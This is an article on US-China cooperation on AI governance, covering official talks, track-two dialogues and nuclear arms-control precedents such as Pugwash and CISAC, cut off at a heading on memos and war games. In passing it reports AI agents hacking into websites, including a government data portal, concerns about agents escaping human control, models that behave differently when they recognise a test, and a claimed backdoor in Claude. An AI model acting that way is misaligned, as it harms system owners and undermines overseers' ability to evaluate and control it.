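# US-China cooperation on AI governance: official talks, unofficial dialogues and the question of whether a crisis must come first

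## The shared risks and the channels for discussing them

US-China cooperation on AI governance consists of the talks, statements and arrangements through which the United States and China try to manage the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to both. The two countries are the world's leading AI powers, and their companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents, and their leaders had endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had no treaty and no written limit on the models that either country may build.

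The United States and China are holding these discussions as rivals. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China through export controls, and President Donald Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Outside government, scholars, scientists and former officials have held their own meetings on AI since 2019. What any of these meetings can achieve depends on who attends and how much the two sides ask of each other.

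### The risks that both governments call shared

The least disputed shared risk is misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it withheld the model from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call that announcement the turning point in the push to restart official talks. A criminal gang could use such a model to look for a way into the systems of a hospital or power company. Another fear is that a chatbot could give someone with little laboratory training the guidance on biological weapons that once had to come from an expert.

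After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On the Chinese side, the chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called in July for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal networks, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees preventing such misuse as the clearest opening for early cooperation.

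Another shared risk is that AI systems will act outside human control. The concern is mainly about agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the American company OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Bessent has named uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for the official talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew its account from Chinese state media.

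The third risk is military error or escalation. For example, software monitoring radar might label an exercise as an attack, and commanders might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Xiao argues that a government that distrusts the other side may lack the time and information to tell a technical failure from a hostile act, and may retaliate against an accident. This is plausible, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or widening a war are still lacking.

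The term "shared risks" covers accidents and third parties but excludes what the two states fear from each other. At Geneva, the American delegation raised China's own misuse of AI, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). China's national vulnerability database has listed what it describes as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, which led Alibaba to ban its staff from using Claude. These mutual fears make the shared risks harder to act on, because a network's owner may struggle to tell a stray AI agent from a spy.

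The list also comes more from Washington than from Beijing. Xiao concedes that China has not publicly set out an agenda for the renewed dialogue, which has left Americans to shape many of the proposed topics. Xiao would add social harms, such as AI's effects on children and jobs, where goodwill would be easy to show.

### Who talks to whom

Official dialogue, or track one, brings together serving officials who speak for their governments. Only they can commit a state to anything. At Geneva, American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met officials from six Chinese bodies, including the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's own foreign affairs office. But officials with the authority to negotiate may not understand the technology. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities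 and specialised safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier models while governments hold the power to decide. That gap is a good part of the case for unofficial channels.

Track-two dialogue takes place between people outside government, usually off the record. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on Montville's work, define it as interaction that helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions without formal negotiation or bargaining for advantage. Participants can suggest ideas that no official could voice without seeming to concede something, and their governments can disown those ideas without consequence. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of track-two discussions that officials later took over, according to a guide by the Nuclear Threat Initiative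 (NTI). Oslo is famous because it is unusual, and it does not show how often such talks produce nothing.

In a track 1.5 dialogue, some serving officials join the scholars, business people and former officials. They attend in an unofficial capacity, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), and neither this format nor track two carries the weight of government-to-government talks. The advantage over track two is that these officials hear the arguments first-hand. The line between the two can blur, because people outside government sometimes attend under something close to official instructions.

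A committee of scientists is a standing group, usually under a national academy, that meets regularly with a counterpart group from the other country. The model is the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which the US National Academy of Sciences formed in 1980 as a permanent body with a rotating membership of scientists, policy specialists and military experts. It began by meeting with Soviet scientists and added a dialogue with China in 1988. The National Academies say its agendas include many issues too sensitive for formal channels. The committee describes its channels as "Track II", but it differs from other track-two dialogues in its technical focus and its permanence, since the same institutions keep meeting whether or not relations are good that year.

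| Channel | Who sits in the room | Whom they speak for | What they may promise | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue (track one) | Serving officials | Their governments | Whatever their leaders have authorised, up to a binding agreement | Both governments; the public usually gets a separate statement from each |
| Track 1.5 dialogue | Some serving officials, with scholars, business people and former officials | Themselves, even the officials | Nothing on a government's behalf | The officials present, and colleagues whom they brief |
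| Track-two dialogue | Scholars, former officials, business people | Themselves | To pass an idea on | Officials, if participants have access to them; sometimes readers of a joint paper |
| Committee of scientists | Members of a standing group, often with technical or military backgrounds | Themselves, under an academy's name | To meet again and to study a question together | The academy, and the government that it advises |

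### How far cooperation can go

People who disagree about whether the United States and China can cooperate on AI often mean different things by "cooperate". Suppose the two governments want to do something about AI agents that break into computers abroad.

The least demanding step for the two countries is to exchange views. American and Chinese specialists could describe to each other how they keep an agent inside its test environment. This would take some of the officials' time and might reveal information to the other side. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to stay at this level for now. They propose that specialists share methods and that each government then act for its own reasons. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and contrast it with a negotiation, in which one side restrains itself only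 because the other does.

Agreeing on terms is a little harder, because words chosen now constrain later talks. The two governments could define an AI incident as any case in which an agent enters computers in the other country without the owner's permission, whichever company ran the agent. They have not published a definition. The investor Stephen Wu asked, in comments carried by The Straits Times, whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Even the name of the subject differs between the two sides' accounts. The White House announced in September 2026 that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" throughout its report of the same agreement,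 *Urgent* (2026).

Statements of principle belong at this level too, even when they look like limits. In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the only things to negotiate were the timing and setting of the announcement.

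Cooperation starts to carry disadvantages for each government when it has to report incidents to the other. A rule might, for example, give Washington twelve hours to tell Beijing that an American company's AI agent has got into a Chinese port's network, and require the same of Beijing. The government making the call would admit a failure, reveal something about what its country's models can do and give the other government grounds for complaint. The government receiving the call would have to decide whether to believe it. The AI incident channel of September 2026 is meant for this kind of message, though Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Xiao would begin with something smaller, named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Someone must also be able to act on a call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic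 Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise what follows.

If both governments agreed to limits, such as forbidding their companies to test agents with hacking skills on internet-connected machines, developers would work more slowly and each side would worry that the other was cheating. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, hopes for safety agreements that place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

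Bessent said that Trump and Xi both want a human involved before either country starts a "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This verbal understanding dates from November 2026, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Until the two governments define in writing what counts as a major operation and as human involvement, it is safer to treat the understanding as a principle than as a rule.

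Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, demands the most from both countries. For the imagined ban on connected tests, inspectors would have to examine the network equipment and activity logs at the other country's test sites. A government could prove its good faith only by opening some of its most closely guarded facilities to its main rival. The two sides could rely on trust instead, but then neither would know whether the other was complying.

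The claim that cooperation needs a crisis means something different at each of these levels. It is weak as a claim about exchanging views, at least if a crisis means a disaster. Biden and Xi endorsed government talks in November 2023 without one, as The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) records, although alarm over Mythos helped to revive the talks in 2026. The two countries also agreed on the sentence about nuclear weapons without an AI accident. For notification, the claim would be that the two governments will not settle the details of their channel until they need to use it. The claim is most sweeping for limits and verification, where it means that only a frightening event will move them. The two countries have adopted no written limit and no means of checking one, so there is no counterexample to this claim, but three years without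 a treaty do not prove it.

### Official milestones, November 2023 to November 2026

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi endorse government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first such talks.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
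- September 2026, United States: officials hold a first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: during Xi's state visit, the two sides agree to establish the AI dialogue (the "SI Dialogue" in American documents) and the AI incident channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi discuss AI; Bessent says the next day that they agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

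## Committees of scientists in arms control, with Moscow and with Beijing

The practice of using committees of scientists comes from nuclear arms control. American and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957 to discuss weapons that their governments could barely discuss with each other, and American and Chinese scientists began doing the same in 1988. Admirers of these committees credit them with helping to bring about arms control treaties. If they are right, rivals can prepare an agreement without waiting for a disaster, and the United States and China could try this with AI.

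Several conditions have to hold for unofficial contact to change official policy. The scientists need a technical problem that both countries face, so that each side can check the other's reasoning. The same people have to keep meeting, because participants tend to recite the official position at first and may admit to doubts once they know each other. They have to learn what the other side means by its terms. Someone with power at home has to listen to them. Even then, officials are most likely to take up an idea when they want a proposal and don't have one.

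### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The best-known case concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* explains why American scientists came to think that even a purely defensive weapon could do harm. The simplest and cheapest way to counter a missile shield is to build more warheads, so if one side built a shield, the other would expand its arsenal.

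The scientists also thought that missile defences would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. The defence is nearly useless against all 1,000. But if one country strikes first and destroys 850 of the other's missiles, the other can fire only 150 back, and the defence can stop them all. Both governments could work this out, so each would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

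American scientists took the argument to the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one met in 1957. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman, paid for that meeting, which was inspired by a manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued two years earlier. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other opportunity to talk about security. But *Communicators in the Cold War*, a study of these contacts, finds that the scientists needed something smaller than the conferences to have an effect on politics.

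At the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, participants proposed a separate US-Soviet study group on arms control. It became known as the Doty group after Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led its American side from 1962 until 1975. The physicist Richard Garwin, who travelled to Moscow with the group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it met in the Presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the country's most prestigious scientific institution.

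By 1964, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel, American scientists were telling Soviet colleagues, including the senior physicist Lev Artsimovich, that a determined enemy could defeat any ABM system and that the two countries should limit such systems by treaty. The idea was strange to many of the Soviet scientists. Soviet military planners still hoped to pre-empt an American attack by striking first in a crisis, so they hardly saw an incentive to strike first as an objection to ABM systems.

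Some of the scientists changed their minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical, though accounts of his opinions vary. He was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, and two Americans who knew him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Rani considers this strong evidence that the contacts altered what participants believed. It also suggests that one conference would have achieved little, because it took several conversations to persuade him.

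The argument then had to reach the Soviet leadership. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders heard about the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group. Several of the scientists had personal or institutional ties to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister or the commission that handled arms control. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent who may also have reported to the leadership.

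The American scientists lost the argument at first. According to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019), a history of scientists' part in arms control, the Johnson administration conceded in 1967 that no available system could stop a Soviet attack, but decided to build a modest one against China. President Richard Nixon kept the project under a new name. But Doty, who led the American side of the study group, was a friend of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Doty, Garwin and the physicists Wolfgang Panofsky and Sidney Drell advised Kissinger informally during his negotiations with Moscow, so Doty could put the group's arguments directly to the White House.

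The United States and the Soviet Union still held official talks on strategic weapons for a year and a half before agreeing, in May 1971, to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defence (PIR Center, 2021). They signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile launchers, and an amendment in 1974 reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

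### Whether the scientists made the difference

The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista both give the networks much of the credit for the treaty. Adler traces it to a community of American experts who worked out the theory of arms control at home. The US government based its negotiations on their ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* focuses more on how Moscow came to accept them. As Rani reports the argument, Soviet scientists had access to the leaders and used it at the right moments, and none of the leaders' other reasons for wanting a treaty would have been enough.

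A sceptic can explain the treaty without crediting the scientists. Soviet ABM projects had gone badly, and if the leaders' technical advisers had told them that no system would work, they gave up almost nothing by promising not to build one. Brezhnev and his prime minister also wanted some arms control success to improve relations with Washington. Even if no Soviet scientist had ever gone to Pugwash, Soviet leaders would still have heard the case against ABMs from American officials during the negotiations.

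There is little evidence to settle whether the scientists influenced Soviet policy. Hardly any records survive of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders, though this may only reflect the government's secrecy. Soviet officials began calling missile defence destabilising, but they may have adopted the term because Americans responded to it. Panofsky later credited Doty's group with helping to persuade the Soviets that controls on offence were of little use without controls on defence. He was trying to interest Chinese scientists in a similar dialogue at the time, so he had a reason to put it strongly.

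Soviet scientists also credited the Americans. In 1983, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, a group of them wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling how American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. The letter is good evidence that the Americans influenced the physicists, but weaker evidence that they influenced Brezhnev.

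Rani thinks Soviet leaders were about as likely to have given up on the technology as to still have hopes for it. If they had given up, they would have signed anyway; if they hadn't, the scientists' warnings may have been crucial. Rani still counts the case as a "big win" for track-two diplomacy, which is generous if the odds are even. The record supports a more modest claim, that the meetings changed the minds of some well-connected people, who then favoured a policy their leaders already had other reasons to like.

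Researchers also study Pugwash because it is the famous success. When a reader objected to this choice, Rani replied that the case was meant to show how much such talks can achieve at their best, and that it reveals little about a typical dialogue. Pugwash's achievements were also narrower than its reputation suggests. Rani found no sign that the meetings produced new policy ideas, because the Americans arrived with theirs already formed. The treaty probably did little to slow the arms race directly, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Its larger benefit was to make later negotiations easier, as part of the first arms control agreement between the two countries.

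### Detecting nuclear tests, in 1958 and 1986

A government that gives up testing nuclear weapons wants to know that its rival has stopped too. Distant instruments can pick up the tremor from an underground explosion, but a small explosion can resemble a small earthquake. In 1958 the American and Soviet governments turned to scientists to determine how well anyone could tell explosions from earthquakes.

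President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisers had recommended a test ban that year, in part because it would freeze an American lead in weapons design. At the Geneva Conference of Experts, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met as official delegates, unlike the participants in Pugwash. Their job was to settle the technical questions so that diplomats could negotiate the political ones. The scientists agreed on a way to police a ban, and many people hailed a new era of scientific diplomacy. Then new test data and research exposed loopholes in the scheme, and hopes of a quick treaty faded.

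Panofsky led the American delegation at a follow-up meeting in 1959 on detecting tests in space. He concluded that the attempt to separate the science from the politics had been "essentially a failure". Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists held that verification would be easier than the Americans believed, which also suited their government. By July 1960 Eisenhower's science advisers were telling him that the United States would have to make "a purely political decision" about a test ban.

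A treaty followed in 1963. Wang notes that historians generally attribute it to the leaders' change of heart after the Cuban Missile Crisis rather than to any technical advance. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where checking was hardest. Panofsky thought that the ban on tests in space rested heavily on the experts' 1959 discussions, and scientific advice helped to dispel what President John F. Kennedy called "vague fears" about the risks of a ban. But the treaty came five years after the scientists had agreed on their scheme, so shared technical work was not sufficient in this case.

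On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The aim, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The stations would also gather data for better estimates of the size of explosions, which an existing agreement capped at 150 kilotons.

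A private group had obtained access that governments had not. A spokesman for the Soviet Academy told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that no foreigners had ever before been allowed within 100 kilometres of the Soviet test site. American and Soviet scientists ran the stations there together, and in September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions nearby to test the instruments' sensitivity. The arrangement was one-sided, however. The same spokesman thought Soviet scientists were unlikely to go to Nevada to monitor American tests, because Moscow did not want to seem to condone them.

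*Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits the project with getting stalled negotiations moving, partly because the scientists concluded that, contrary to American allegations, Soviet tests had not exceeded the size limit. The claim has some merit, since the US Senate finally consented in September 1990 to two treaties from the 1970s that restricted the size of nuclear explosions. But the stations did not lead to a full ban, because several American administrations wanted to keep testing new warhead designs. The project weakened the argument that nobody could check a ban, but governments could still openly oppose one.

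### CISAC and its Chinese counterpart

Pugwash was not backed by any single institution, and the NRDC project had only one purpose. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), a standing group of the National Academy of Sciences, was an attempt to keep the contact going. Several of its members had served on the president's science advisory committee, which gave them a more direct way to influence policy. Nixon dissolved that committee in 1973, frustrated by scientists' opposition to his missile defences.

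In 1988 Panofsky chaired CISAC, which had sixteen members. Doty was one, and so was Garwin, who had helped turn the hydrogen bomb into a usable weapon. Other members included a former chief of staff of the US Air Force and a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. Private foundations and the academy's own funds paid for the work. Meetings with the Soviet academy produced no communiqués or public reports, so that participants could be frank, but the committee kept the US government informed of its plans and what it heard. Panofsky explained that Pugwash also aimed to influence the public, which CISAC deliberately avoided.

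Panofsky was advising the Chinese government on a new particle collider in Beijing, and in May 1988 he used a visit there to propose a dialogue on nuclear weapons. About thirty people came to hear him, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. They asked where CISAC's money came from and whether governments took its advice. Panofsky admitted that he could not be certain about the second question. The Chinese scientists pointed out that their country had no private body of this kind and that any committee they formed would depend on the state.

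Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme and the person who mattered most, stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist and a friend of both men, arranged a lunch for the next day, at which Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best. Years later it emerged that Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. When an American delegation came for a formal two-day meeting in October 1988, Zhu again did not attend, but the Chinese participants reported to him each evening and he suggested what they should ask and say the next day.

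Zhu's group took the name Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control in 1991. Its members were all government employees, many of them close to the weapons programme, whereas CISAC was a well-connected private body. Wang finds that this difference did not much hinder the talks. It may even have helped, because ideas raised in the talks reached Zhu, who advised China's leaders.

Politics still interrupted the contact. Meetings due in the United States in 1989 or 1990 apparently never took place, probably because the academy suspended exchanges after the killings around Tiananmen Square. The two groups resumed in California in October 1991, with Zhu leading the Chinese delegation. At the end of the decade a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. The accusation disrupted the scientists' discussions and ended a separate programme in which weapons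 laboratories in the two countries worked together to protect nuclear material. The committee's dialogue survived, and a Chinese participant in other nuclear talks said in 2020 that it was still going.

The dialogue's effect on Chinese policy is hard to establish. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and Garwin counted the test ban signature among the dialogue's achievements. Panofsky believed that the talks had helped to persuade Beijing to give up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which use bombs for jobs such as excavation. But He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky about these explosions and later changed his mind, insisted that he had worked out for himself that the pollution would be unacceptable. The Chinese archives that might show what the leaders thought remain largely closed.

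The Chinese scientists also used what they learned about arms control to help the weapons programme. When Washington proposed a full test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded their government to speed up its testing before a ban could take effect. China announced a moratorium on 29 July 1996, hours after the last explosion in the series. Such dialogues give each country's experts a better idea of what the other country will do next, which they can use to compete as well as to cooperate.

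The most visible product of the committees' twenty years of meetings is an English-Chinese and Chinese-English glossary of nuclear security terms, published in 2008. The glossary was useful because American and Chinese specialists had real trouble with the vocabulary. In another set of talks, Chinese participants objected to the word "deterrence", which to them suggested blackmail, and looked alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. CISAC has since taken on an English-Chinese glossary of cybersecurity terms, which the National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* lists as in progress.

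### The nuclear dialogue that stayed unofficial

A track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for an attempt to lead Beijing from unofficial talks into official ones. American and Chinese participants met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half of them in Beijing and half in Hawaii. According to *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the process, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Washington wanted to understand Chinese nuclear thinking and prepare the way for talks between the governments.

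The Chinese participants began with prepared talking points. It took three to five years before they would readily mention that a subject was under debate in Beijing, according to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) by Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part. The two sides needed four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither country gains by striking first or by building more weapons. The Chinese took it to mean the overall balance of power, and wondered whether Americans who sought stability wanted to stop China's rise.

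After that the talks became much more informative. In 2008 the Americans learned of a high-level review in Beijing of China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Chinese military's missile force, which had stayed away from the early rounds, sent officers who sat against the back wall and later moved to the table to present papers. By the 2010s the Beijing meetings drew more than eighty people. Chinese participants started to disagree with one another in front of the Americans.

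The unofficial dialogue never led to official talks. Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao had agreed in 2006 to begin a nuclear dialogue, but it produced only one seminar, at the Pentagon in April 2008. China postponed the next session that year over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Obama administration issued a new invitation and waited. Chinese leaders expected that official talks would bring pressure to disclose more about their forces, and they did not want nuclear weapons to define their relationship with Washington as they had defined Moscow's. Later the Chinese side added that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well.

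The Americans had meant the dialogue to lead to official talks, but Beijing took it as a reason not to hold them, which should worry anyone planning a similar route for AI. Roberts, a former Pentagon official who attended most of the meetings, reports that Chinese experts seemed unanimous in advising their leaders to accept the American invitation, but the Communist Party overruled them. One of the experts told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

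The two sides explain the end of the dialogue differently. In 2018 China called off the autumn meeting in Beijing, and in 2019 no officers from its missile force came to Hawaii. The American sponsor set a deadline of March 2020 for rescheduling and closed the dialogue when the Chinese missed it. Santoro and Gromoll emphasise these absences and Beijing's refusal of official talks. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who writes in the volume that Roberts edited, accepts that Washington gave those reasons but adds others. The United States had sanctioned the Chinese military's equipment department and its chief, Chinese participants were finding it harder to get visas, and American border officials had harassed several of them. The two accounts are compatible, since by 2018 neither government was willing to put up with much inconvenience to keep the meetings going.

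Roberts still judges the dialogue a success because each side came to understand how the other reasoned about nuclear weapons. But he concedes that American policy did not adapt to what the participants had learned, so the talks failed to reach American decision-makers as well as Chinese ones. In an earlier American assessment, *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, Wheeler (2014) concluded that such talks were worth continuing as long as nobody expected too much of them, which seems about right on the record to 2019.

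When scholars from the two countries met again in Shanghai in March 2024, the Chinese specialist Liu Chong found that earlier points of agreement were also weakening, according to Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. American scholars had previously accepted in private that their country was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. Now a prominent American told the meeting that the United States could live with retaliation by a few warheads but not by dozens or hundreds. China's arsenal had grown in the meantime, so lost familiarity was not the only cause. By then the two governments had official arms control talks, but China suspended them in July 2024, again over arms sales to Taiwan.

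The unofficial meetings have continued. In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard University and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a track-two dialogue in China, where participants suggested that the two countries notify each other of missile launches. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that the American delegation afterwards briefed State Department officials. So the Americans, at least, still have a way to pass ideas to their government.

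### What an AI committee might lack

An AI committee on the CISAC model would have trouble finding the right members. CISAC could recruit people who had designed nuclear weapons but had since moved to universities or other work. They no longer had a stake in any particular weapon, and their knowledge stayed useful. Garwin had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, and this still gave him standing with Chinese bomb designers in 1988. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI models work for the companies that build them, and if they leave, their knowledge may be out of date within a year.

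Company employees could join, but they would bring difficulties that Panofsky's colleagues did not have. Their contracts may forbid them to describe how their employer trains or tests its models. Their employer also stands to gain or lose from any limit the committee recommends, and often competes directly with the other side's companies. A Chinese scientist listening to an American employee argue for slower development would have to ask whose interest the argument served. Soviet scientists asked the same about Americans who opposed missile defence, but those Americans had no commercial stake in missiles, and years of acquaintance helped to reassure the Soviet scientists.

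Arguments about AI would also be harder to check. Scientists in Moscow could work through the case against ABMs by hand, using rough numbers that both sides knew. Finding out whether a particular AI model will stay inside its test environment requires experiments on that model, which only its owner can allow. The committee might do better to start with methods than with particular models. For example, specialists could compare ways of containing an agent without handing over the agent itself.

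The nuclear specialists spent four or five years agreeing on what their terms meant, and the weapons changed little in that time. AI developers release new models every few months, so a committee that took five years to define "loss of control" would end up with a definition suited to systems no longer in use. But scientists from the two countries have been discussing AI since 2019, so a new committee would not start from nothing.

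Independence from government may matter less than Americans tend to assume. Zhu's group had none, yet it kept up a useful dialogue for decades because its members knew the subject and had permission to talk about it. In AI, the people who know the subject are not the ones with permission to discuss it, a problem Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". A ministry can authorise a university professor to attend a dialogue, but the professor may never have worked on a frontier model. Those who have would need their company's permission to talk to competitors, just as Zhu had permission from the Central Military Commission.

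## Unofficial US-Chinese dialogues on AI since 2019

American and Chinese specialists began meeting to discuss military AI in October 2019, more than four years before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing run these meetings as a track-two dialogue. Computer scientists from China and the West started a separate series in 2023. The participants have written glossaries, lists of red lines and proposals for their governments. Some say they contributed to the two leaders' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though the evidence for that is weak.

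### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The idea came from a conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. After a session on AI, Brookings staff asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao, the centre's deputy director, recounted this in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said the Americans feared an arms race in which each country built up its military AI because the other was doing so, and neither could explain its intentions. They began with two countries because they believed nuclear norms had started between the superpowers and spread from there.

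The two teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* That is about two a year. They meet in third countries, but met online during the Covid pandemic. The February 2024 and February 2025 rounds were in Munich. Funding has come from the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

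Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, was leading the American team by January 2025. Other American participants include Ryan Hass, a former White House official who worked on China, and Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese side and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Most of the 17 are scholars of international relations, but two are retired senior colonels who worked at the Chinese military's National Defense University, and one is a director at a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security.

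Much of the value of the Chinese participants on that list comes from their closeness to the state, as it did with the Chinese weapons scientists who met CISAC. Kahl and Hass are likewise useful to the Chinese because of their connections in Washington. Some readers may object that people so close to the state cannot speak for themselves, but the main difficulty is that an American at the table cannot easily tell a Chinese colleague's own opinion from an instructed one. An outsider who doesn't know the colleague's name has no way to tell.

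The shortage of engineers is harder to excuse. Only one of the 17, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, is listed as the head of a technical laboratory, one that studies how people work with computers. None is listed as an employee of a company that builds frontier models. This mattered less while the teams were discussing who may authorise a drone strike, which soldiers and lawyers understand well. But the agenda of such talks has widened to include AI-enabled hacking, biological risks and loss of control, and a professor of international relations can't contribute much to some of the work now proposed. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), for example, Matt Sheehan suggests that specialists compare how they test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test.

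Some of the Chinese participants seem to agree. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow on the team, co-wrote an article titled *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024). In May 2026 Xiao invited a director from Alibaba's research institute onto the Tsinghua CISS podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) to discuss how companies could bring first-hand experience into track-two talks. Meserole now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, so the American side has at least one participant with ties to the companies.

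### Memos and war games

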